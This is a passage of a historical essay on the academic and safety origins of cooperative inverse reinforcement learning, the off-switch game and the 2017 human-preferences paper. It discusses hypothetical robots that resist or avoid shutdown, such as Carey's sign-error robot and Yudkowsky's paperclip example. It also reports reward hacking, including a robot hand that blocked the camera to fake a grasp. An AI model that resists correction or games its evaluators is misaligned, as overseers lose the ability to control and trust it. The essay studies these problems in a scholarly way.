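The paper has a safety motive, which was already on record in the FLI grant. Its introduction opens with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on what the problem means for humanity's future. In the same passage, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the right objectives also matter for practical uses such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. At the end they return to Wiener and propose "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all", but to build machines that provably converge on the right one.

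Under the employer test, the paper is entirely academic work, since all four authors gave Berkeley as their affiliation. The result would be the same whatever the paper was about.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged funding from two public agencies, DARPA and the NSF, and from FLI. They also thanked the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which works on automated driving, and CHAI, which opened only after the first version of the paper appeared.

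The researchers were academics with relevant experience. Abbeel had developed apprenticeship learning with Ng, and Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that people understand what it intends. Filan introduced Hadfield-Menell in 2021 as an incoming assistant professor at MIT. The researchers also had connections with safety groups. MIRI ran its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* with Bostrom's institute at Oxford in May and June 2016. Russell opened the series with a talk at MIRI's offices, and Christiano, Selman and Hadfield-Menell spoke there over the next two weeks.

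The ideas test favours academia, though less clearly than the reference list suggests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated earlier IRL methods as special cases of CIRL in which the human follows a fixed policy. They took the principal-agent problem from economics, where an employer has to reward a worker without being able to measure everything that matters. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1991 that the employer should weaken the rewards for tasks that are easy to measure, because strong rewards draw effort away from the other tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that workers have desires of their own, while a robot's goals go wrong only because nobody can write down the right ones.

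*Superintelligence* is the only recent work on AI catastrophe among the CIRL paper's nearly 30 references. The paper does not cite Dewey's 2011 paper on value learning, but Russell very probably knew the idea, since he and Dewey had drafted the FLI research priorities together. Safety writing may therefore have contributed more to CIRL than the citations show.

An academic group had already published a model similar to CIRL in 2014. Alan Fern, Prasad Tadepalli and two colleagues modelled a digital assistant that infers a user's hidden goal and helps to achieve it. Fern and Tadepalli had earlier worked with Aaron Wilson on learning from comparisons of trajectories. Researchers now call CIRL and similar models assistance games, and *The Oversight Game* credits Fern's group with introducing them independently.

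Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the 2014 model as a special case of their own. The main difference is that Fern's group treated the user as part of the environment, so the user could not decide to teach the assistant. Other academics were already studying how best to teach learning machines, so someone would probably have combined the two ideas before long. It is less likely that a researcher interested only in better assistants would have used the result to ask whether a machine would let people turn it off.

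### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell gave a talk on that question at MIRI's offices on 8 June 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, described the talk as a follow-up to the CIRL paper.

The worry was that a machine would resist shutdown even if nobody had given it an instinct to survive. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, traced the general argument to Omohundro. It also built on *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues, which came mainly from MIRI. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or turn it off. Soares and his co-authors had tried to make a machine corrigible by adding something to its utility function, but they could only make it indifferent between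 disabling its switch and switching itself off.

The off-switch game is a very small CIRL game. The robot is considering an action $a$ whose value to the human, $U_a$, it does not know. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives the human $U_a$.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it act, which gives $U_a$, or switches it off, which gives 0.

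A rational human lets the robot act only if $U_a$ is at least 0, so waiting gives whichever is larger, $U_a$ or 0. The central result is that

$$E[\max(U_a, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U_a], 0).$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U_a$ could be either positive or negative. The robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good, and the same reasoning shows that free information like this can't hurt a decision-maker. Russell made this comparison in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) put online.

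Suppose a robot wants to throw out a pile of old newspapers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner would be pleased, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance that she is keeping them for a reason, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ on average. If the robot waits for her to decide and she chooses correctly, it avoids the −20, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average.

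Waiting can be better than both of the other options only if her choice depends on the value of the action. If the robot were switched off at random, it would learn nothing about the newspapers from that.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows where to go and the toddler can't judge its driving. For a robot whose belief about $U_a$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they showed that the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

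$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ measures how quickly the human's probability of letting the robot act rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from her choice. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to the action's value. As the robot becomes more certain, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and the benefit disappears.

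Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer makes the robot more uncertain than that, it defers more readily but chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The paper gives more mixed results than its predecessor on several of the tests. Abbeel now listed OpenAI as well as Berkeley as an affiliation. Open Philanthropy, FLI and CHAI supported the work, as did the NSF, which also paid for Hadfield-Menell's graduate fellowship. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published it in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, an academic venue, but the problem came from safety researchers outside universities.

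*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows the same mixture. It extended the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The work grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme and had a grant from the Australian Research Council.

### A robot that is sure of its estimate

The main objection follows from the formula for $\Delta$. A robot that keeps learning becomes more certain, and the more certain it is, the fewer human mistakes it will put up with. The newspaper example shows how quickly this happens:

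| Robot's confidence that its owner would be pleased | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

Hadfield-Menell accepted in the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview that a robot which starts out with an incentive to accept human control should be expected to lose it as it learns. This does little harm if the robot is right about what its owner wants, but it is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong.

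He described a way this could happen, which he had studied with Smitha Milli and others in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). If a robot assumes that people care about only a few things, it becomes overconfident about their preferences and disobeys more often than it should. When an order makes sense only because of a concern the robot has left out, the robot treats the order as a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with MIRI's support, made the problem more precise. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. In that case, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever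 the human says.

The human loses 50 when the robot has the error and $\theta$ is 1. This happens 5% of the time, so she loses an average of 2.5 from it, more than she can gain from all the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects the risky action to be better than shutting down under either value of $\theta$. The robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it doesn't account for the possibility of a mistake in its program.

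If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But in another version of the game, the faulty robot avoids the place where the switch works. Carey concluded that the off-switch theorems were no substitute for a working shutdown button.

Other researchers found that the result depends on further assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes, such as repeating the game, allowing for human irrationality or making human feedback costly, can lead to a robot that resists correction. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues studied what happens when each player can see things that the other can't. In some of these games, even a robot with exactly the same goals as the human avoids shutdown, because it has information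 she lacks.

Yudkowsky, who worked at MIRI, argued that a robot might resist being switched off before it became certain of what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument with a robot that wrongly assumes people want the universe full of paperclips but doesn't know which colour they prefer. It could let people switch it off, since they know the colour. But it would achieve its goal better by stopping them, finding out the colour and then making the paperclips. A robot clever enough to foresee this has a reason to protect itself even while it is uncertain.

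Russell replied that a robot could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. A robot that started with a wide enough range of possible goals would keep asking and acting cautiously. He also argued that the off-switch theorem applies to continued observation, because observing is an action that people might object to, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. He added that if the robot's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without the robot.

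Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops looking for evidence when more of it is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before the robot is certain. He thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the robot far from human values at that point. A machine with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but it still wouldn't let people correct it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The off-switch paper gives Yudkowsky some support here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed as a limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U_a$. They wrote that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Yudkowsky's robot does this, so the theorem does not rule out its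 behavior.

Russell's reply works if the robot starts with a range of possible goals that includes the true one, or one with nearly the same effects. Carey doubted that designers could manage this, because the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and no computer could do the full calculation. A goal can also look almost right but have terrible effects. For example, a car's reward might cover everything about driving except cyclists.

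In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell said that designers will almost certainly leave out some of what people care about, so they should make a robot listen to people more than its own estimates would justify.

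## The 2017 human-preferences paper and its sources

In the CIRL navigation experiment, a program stood in for the human. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on the judgements of real people, mostly contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" aimed to let ordinary people teach a machine tasks that they could recognise when done correctly but could not perform themselves. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, can need thousands of hours of experience to learn a game, and nobody has time to rate all of it.

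### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues put a reward model between the person and the agent. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers that she can't tell.
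3. Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers so far.

The person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore gives each step a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that she prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. The formula gives $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or 73%. But people sometimes press the wrong key however clear the difference is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. A random answer favours the first clip half the time, which brings the prediction down to

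$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.71.$$

The allowance matters most when the choice is obvious. If one clip is 10 points better and the person picks the other by mistake, the plain formula gives her answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the reward model might change a lot to fit that one mistake. With the allowance, the probability is about 5%.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, which is a mild form of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had found in demonstrations. To resolve it, Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and scaled them to a fixed spread.

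The program also chooses which pairs of clips to show a person. It trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averages their outputs to get the agent's reward. From about ten times as many pairs as it needs, it picks those on which the three models disagree most. If the models predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a person will prefer the left clip, the program is likely to show the pair. If all three predict 50%, it skips the pair, even though the answer is just as hard to predict. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

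### What the experiments found

Most of the tasks already had a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. For example, they covered the Atari score with a black box and blanked out the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also let an attempt continue after a robot fell over, because ending it would have given the agent information about the task.

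| Task | Human comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | About 35 minutes to an hour each | Close to RL with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | About 5 hours each | Mixed |
| Backflips | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Succeeded |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | About an hour | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

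For comparison, they also trained agents on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. In the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. But each human result came from a single run, and in two of the eight tasks one of the authors gave the answers. The true rewards in these tasks were also simple formulas of position and speed.

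The Atari games were harder. With the program's answers, agents came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved but never matched it. Human answers usually gave similar or slightly worse results. With them, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

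In a few cases the learned reward worked better than the true one. Enduro gives points for overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance, so ordinary RL has little to learn from. People preferred clips in which the agent just got closer to the next car, so the learned reward gave it credit for progress before it could overtake. A four-legged robot called Ant also learned more from people's comparisons than from those generated by a program, because the contractors had instructions to favour clips in which it stood upright.

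With 1,400 comparisons, training on the program's answers also worked slightly better than training on the true reward in the robotics tasks. This is harder to explain, because the answers contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model learns to reward whatever usually comes before success. In the NIPS reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which the conference accepted, one reviewer found this explanation unconvincing and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another suspected that people judge a clip partly by where it seems to be leading. If so, the reward model learns a mixture of reward and expected future reward, which may help the agent in the same task but could mislead it in a new one.

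The backflip was a better test of the method's purpose, since the robot's standard task had no reward for it. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to write one by hand, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a formula that OpenAI researchers wrote in two hours. It multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor that depends partly on height. The robot that used it flipped, though less elegantly than the one that learned from 900 comparisons. Those comparisons took less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves, so these results don't show that a contractor could have taught them as quickly.

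Learning the reward from people did not prevent reward hacking. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. Leike and colleagues explained that an exploring agent reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If its estimate is too high, the agent will seek those situations out. People can correct such errors by making more comparisons during training.

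The human evaluators could correct only what they could see. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which fixed that one case, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons worked better than scores. In the robotics tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted each clip's true total reward, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Clips were more useful than single frames, since people need a moment to understand what they are looking at.

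### Where the ingredients came from

Nearly every part of the method has a precedent in earlier papers, most of which Christiano and colleagues named. They wrote that their algorithm follows the "same basic approach" as the work of Akrour and colleagues, who had also learned a reward from rankings and trained an agent to maximise it. They took their feedback method from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who had used comparisons of short pieces of behaviour. The formula for predicting people's answers comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game. The method for choosing clips resembles one that Christian Daniel and other robotics researchers published in 2014.

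The RL algorithms also came from elsewhere. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which Abbeel had helped to develop. For the Atari games, they used a method by Volodymyr Mnih and others, mostly at DeepMind. By the ideas test, the paper drew mostly on university work and partly on work from a company laboratory.

Christiano and colleagues had to change what they borrowed. Akrour and colleagues had worked with small problems and with robots that had four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and had assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The robots in the 2017 paper had dozens of degrees of freedom, and nobody could have listed the relevant features of an Atari screen, so a neural network had to learn the reward from the images. Akrour's group had also asked people to rank whole performances. By using short clips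 instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

Wilson and colleagues had assumed that their program could put the agent in any situation. That doesn't work for a complicated robot, because it could never reach most randomly chosen positions. The clips in the 2017 experiments therefore usually began from different situations, which made the comparisons harder to interpret. If the robot is already running at the start of one clip and on the ground at the start of the other, the person may be judging the start as much as the behaviour. To limit this in the Atari games, the researchers told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

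"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its main contribution as scaling learning from human feedback up to deep RL and much more complex behaviour, at a practical cost. For an Atari game, it estimates that cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage.

Two of the three reviewers were unimpressed. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, "without any major difficulties". Another thought it was too similar to existing preference-based RL and that using a neural network on harder tasks was not much of an algorithmic advance. The third thought the problem important and the approach interesting, and expected the paper to get a lot of attention.

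The critics were partly right about the method, and the authors agreed that scale was the main novelty. Even the move to large networks was part of a trend. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Abbeel, for instance, had combined IRL with deep learning in 2016. But nobody yet knew whether a few thousand quick judgements would be enough to train a deep network, and the step is easier to call trivial after seeing the results. The reviews are good evidence that specialists in 2017 saw the paper as a continuation of academic work, but weaker evidence that somebody else had been about to take the same step.

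### The claim that the method is a CIRL game

Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. This remark does not appear in the conference version, which has a shorter account of related work.

The claim is formally defensible. The human's possible actions are the four buttons on the screen, and the definition of CIRL doesn't require good play, so a clumsy human and a short-sighted agent can still be playing the game.

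But the agent lacks the behaviour that made CIRL attractive. Suppose the three reward models predict 12, 12 and −18 for some action, and a safer action is worth 1 under all of them. The risky action averages 2, so the agent learns to take it. A robot that solved the CIRL game would notice the disagreement. If it could find out which model was right at a cost of 0.5, it would do that first and take the risky action only if the answer was 12. Treating the three models as equally likely, this is worth

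$$\frac{12 + 12 + 1}{3} - 0.5 = 7.8.$$

Christiano and colleagues' system uses the disagreement among its reward predictors only to choose which clips to show. The agent maximises the predictors' average as if it were the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that maximising the average is the best policy when no more information is coming. But more information keeps coming during training, and the agent does not plan to get it or wait for it.

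The human also has a smaller role than in CIRL, where she can choose actions in order to teach. The contractors were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw. A contractor who understood the reward model might have given more helpful answers by exaggerating some preferences, but nobody asked the contractors to do this.

In the abstract on the conference website, Christiano and colleagues present it as a strength that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". In CIRL, a robot learns the goal through its behaviour, so the two can't be separated in this way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) built an approach to alignment on the separation, with one part of the system learning what to achieve and the other learning how to achieve it.

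The difference affects safety as well as efficiency. In the off-switch argument, the robot defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, so the argument doesn't apply to an agent that treats its estimate as the truth. People could correct the 2017 agents because the engineers kept sending new comparisons to the reward model, and the agents had no way to stop them.

CIRL therefore describes the 2017 method better than it explains where the method came from. The algorithm would work the same way if nobody had defined CIRL.

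### The authors and their reasons

None of the six authors listed a university as an employer. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg were at DeepMind. The conference version lists Tom Brown under Google Brain, with a note that he did the work at OpenAI. The two organisations' safety teams did the research together. Under the employer test, universities get no credit for the paper, and the safety community gets credit only if it includes safety teams inside AI laboratories.

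The result is different if the paper is judged by the people involved. Christiano still described himself as a Berkeley researcher in January 2017. Leike and Legg had both written doctoral theses under Marcus Hutter, whose ideal RL agent Dewey had criticised in 2011. Amodei had a doctorate from Princeton. People from both sides also commented on drafts. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot had co-written a paper on learning rewards from human scores, while Owain Evans had received one of FLI's 2015 grants.

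*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* thanks OpenAI and DeepMind for their support and names no outside grants. Christiano had, however, received an earlier grant from FLI for AI safety research, which *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) puts at $50,000. The grant's project summary warned that autonomous systems could be dangerous if they pursued an incorrect or incomplete goal, and that human control would become more limiting and expensive as AI improved.

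A single Atari run cost about $60, so a lack of money probably had not kept universities from doing the experiment. Developing the method cost more, because it took many runs and the time of well-paid engineers, but a university group with a modest grant could have afforded something similar.

The paper gives two motives. It opens with a practical one, that RL had succeeded mainly where the reward was easy to specify and that solving this would extend the reach of machine learning. It then connects badly specified rewards to recent concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The companies' announcements put safety first. OpenAI called removing the need for hand-written goals "one step towards building safe AI systems", and DeepMind's team warned that getting a goal slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

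Christiano had been giving the same reasons for years before the announcement, which suggests they weren't just for show. By his own account, he first wrote about the idea in 2015. His essay *Concrete approval-directed agents* appeared on Arbital, a website that carried many explanations of alignment problems. In it, he assumed that a powerful RL algorithm already existed and asked how to use it to build a system that acts according to its user's values. He wanted a design that would become more helpful as the AI became more capable, and he called it a failure of scalability if a design did not.

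He also saw that the main practical difficulty was the expense of human feedback. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains that a system trained on people's judgements can't rely on one fixed collection of them, because its answers change as it learns and somebody has to judge the new ones too. Christiano thought that this expense was an especially hard constraint for keeping AI under control. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, he listed an objection he had met, that a machine could learn human goals from plentiful existing data, whereas training its decisions directly needed expensive feedback. He replied that learning goals, for instance by IRL, and seeking approval were complements rather than substitutes.

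The 2017 method supports this, since it learns a goal from people's approval. It also addresses the objection that human feedback takes too much human time. No one could rate every step of a 50-million-step Atari run, but the 5,500 pairs of clips contain only about 275,000 steps, roughly 0.5% of the run.

The 2017 paper doesn't cite these essays, so its reference list makes its origins look more academic than they were. The essays explain why someone worried about advanced AI would try to reduce the amount of human feedback needed, though they contain no learning rule that the paper needed. Akrour and colleagues had also tried to reduce the number of rankings, but to train robots, so safety was not the only reason to work on this problem.

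In his January 2017 slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) set out a broader plan to take whatever AI systems worked and produce an aligned version of each that was nearly as efficient. If the aligned version were much less efficient, developers would be tempted to skimp on alignment. This helps explain why he wanted to use deep RL, then among the most successful methods, even though a simpler learner might have been easier to analyse.

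In 2023, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it did work. He expected serious problems. People might not be able to judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers would start on those problems, and so that he could build more ambitious methods on top of it.

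Christiano wrote this after ChatGPT's release, when some safety researchers were blaming RLHF for speeding up AI, so he had a reason to present his motives favorably. But the essays, the grant and the slides all predate the method's commercial success, and they support the main points of his account. Judged by motive, the 2017 paper belongs to the safety community more clearly than any of the earlier preference-based RL papers do. The evidence is strongest for Christiano himself, and a co-author could have been motivated more by practical goals than by safety.

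Christiano also recalled that he had considered using only feedback from a program. Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Without that advice, the paper would have had the same weakness as Wilson and colleagues' experiments with a simulated expert. It would also have lacked the failure on Qbert and the cases where people taught the agent something the true reward did not.

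### University work of the same year

University researchers were still developing their own methods in 2017. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) covers three of these methods alongside the work of Christiano and colleagues. Stone, one of the creators of TAMER, co-wrote the survey.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley also learned a reward from comparisons, using simulated driving, but they focused mainly on asking better questions. Their program constructed new pairs of trajectories, chosen so that each answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible, whereas Christiano and colleagues' program could only choose among clips of what the agent had already done. If 100 rewards still fit the answers so far, a question on which 95 of them predict the same answer will probably eliminate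 only 5, while one that divides them equally will eliminate 50 whatever the person answers.

This addresses a question's value more directly than disagreement among three networks does. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that choosing questions by their expected information would be ideal, but left that to later work. They had shown, however, that a rough method of choosing questions was good enough for far more complicated behaviour.

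COACH, by James MacGlashan, Michael Littman and others, used praise and criticism instead of comparisons. TAMER had assumed that a trainer's rating of an action doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues thought that it often does. A dog owner praises a puppy warmly the first time it sits, then less as sitting becomes a habit. They therefore treated feedback as an estimate of the advantage, a standard quantity in RL:

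$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the total expected from the agent's usual behaviour. If sitting is worth 8 and the puppy's usual behaviour is worth 5, the owner's praise should be about 3. Once the puppy always sits, its usual behaviour is also worth 8 and the praise falls to 0, even though the owner values sitting as much as before.

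COACH put this feedback directly into the learning rule, without a reward model. Zhang and colleagues list a wheeled robot, TurtleBot, among the machines that researchers trained with it. Christiano and colleagues objected that the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which would take far too much human time for a game that took thousands of hours to learn. Their reward model could keep rating the agent after the person stopped giving feedback, but this risked the errors that appeared in Pong.

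Deep TAMER came closest to the same scale. Garrett Warnell of the US Army Research Laboratory released it with Stone and others later in 2017, and it applied TAMER to the images of an Atari bowling game. One network first learned to compress the images into a short description, so that a second network had less to learn from the few ratings people gave. The program also stored ratings and reused them. Its agents eventually bowled better than the people who had trained them.

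Deep TAMER weakens the claim that only safety researchers were trying to combine deep learning with human feedback. But it used ratings of individual actions in one game, while Christiano and colleagues' method used comparisons and worked, at least partly, on a wide range of tasks. Sadigh's project was closer than Deep TAMER to that method in its kind of feedback, but further from it in scale. It was also linked to safety research through one of her co-authors, Anca Dragan, who had helped write the CIRL paper a year earlier.

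## One choice model for demonstrations and comparisons, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Leike, Legg and Amodei, who had co-written the 2017 human-preferences paper, helped to train Atari agents on both demonstrations and comparisons. They started with demonstrations and used comparisons to refine the result. A group that included Dorsa Sadigh did much the same for robot movements in 2019.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explained why such different evidence fits together. Whatever a person does to guide a machine, they treat it as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that she tends to choose options with a high reward:

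$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $\psi$ turns an option into a trajectory, and $r$ gives the trajectory's total reward. The number $\beta$, like Ramachandran and Amir's $\alpha$, measures how reliably she picks the better option. Researchers call this formula the Boltzmann choice rule.

Suppose a robot could follow only three trajectories, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. A person who demonstrates the task chooses among all three. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so she demonstrates the best trajectory 7.39/11.11, or 67%, of the time. If she instead compares two clips, the same formula has two terms in the denominator.

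| Options | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three (a demonstration) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| The best two (a comparison) | 73% | 27% | – |
| The worst two (a comparison) | – | 73% | 27% |

The first row is Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model if the person fully controls the trajectory. The other rows are the 2017 comparison formula without its allowance for random answers.

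The best trajectory is 2.7 times as likely as the middle one whether or not the worst is available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on this property in 1959. The property makes the model simple but sensitive to how an algorithm counts the options. If the algorithm includes ten slightly different versions of the middle trajectory, the predicted chance of the best one falls from 67% to 21%, although the person's real alternatives are much the same. Nobody shows a demonstrator a list of options, so the algorithm has to assume one, and Jeon and colleagues warned that a wrong assumption could lead it to infer the wrong reward.

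The model also covers signals that are less obviously choices. The off-switch game had already treated switching a robot off as a choice about a single action. Jeon and colleagues extended this to switching a robot off mid-task, which they treated as choosing a trajectory that stops at that point over the one the robot was following. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water could have told it to stand still, so the robot should infer that she wants it to move. A clean carpet is also evidence, because it suggests that people have been walking around it and probably want the robot to do so too. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at CHAI, wrote his dissertation on this last kind of inference.

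A demonstration usually carries more information than a comparison. If a person who never makes mistakes could have produced any of 1,000 trajectories, the one she demonstrates is at least as good as each of the other 999. Jeon and colleagues tested the difference on simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares, using 50 different true rewards and ten questions for each. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but could separate the rewards that remained. A program that chose between the two did better than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one that used only comparisons. But the answers were simulated and always correct, so the experiment left out the human mistakes that the Boltzmann rule is supposed to describe.

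### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Ng and Russell had found that many rewards explain the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity each kind of evidence leaves. They assumed unlimited data and a correct model of the person, so their results describe the best any algorithm could do.

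| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfect expert | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a person who follows the Boltzmann rule | Potential shaping, and changes to the rewards for chance outcomes that keep their average the same |
| Boltzmann comparisons of clips of any length | Only changes to the reward for impossible events |
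| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least a change of scale, and in some environments much more |

Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the study in the cat's two-room flat has a potential of 5, the kitchen has a potential of 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the cat gets an extra 4.5 points for walking from the kitchen to the study but loses 0.5 for every later step in the study. Those losses have a discounted total of 4.5, so the cat gains nothing overall and has no reason to change its behaviour. Someone comparing one-step clips would notice the difference, because the new reward favours walking into the study over staying there by an extra 5 points.

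This ambiguity is harmless if the machine only needs to act well. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the best behaviour in any environment.

The ambiguity about chance outcomes can produce a learned reward that misjudges actions once the odds change. Suppose a robot pushes a cup that lands on a tray half the time and on the floor half the time. The true reward is 10 for the tray and −10 for the floor, which averages 0. A reward of −10 for the tray and 10 for the floor has the same average, so both explain a demonstrator's decisions about when to push. If a better gripper then gets the cup onto the tray 90% of the time, pushing is worth 8 under the true reward and −8 under the false one.

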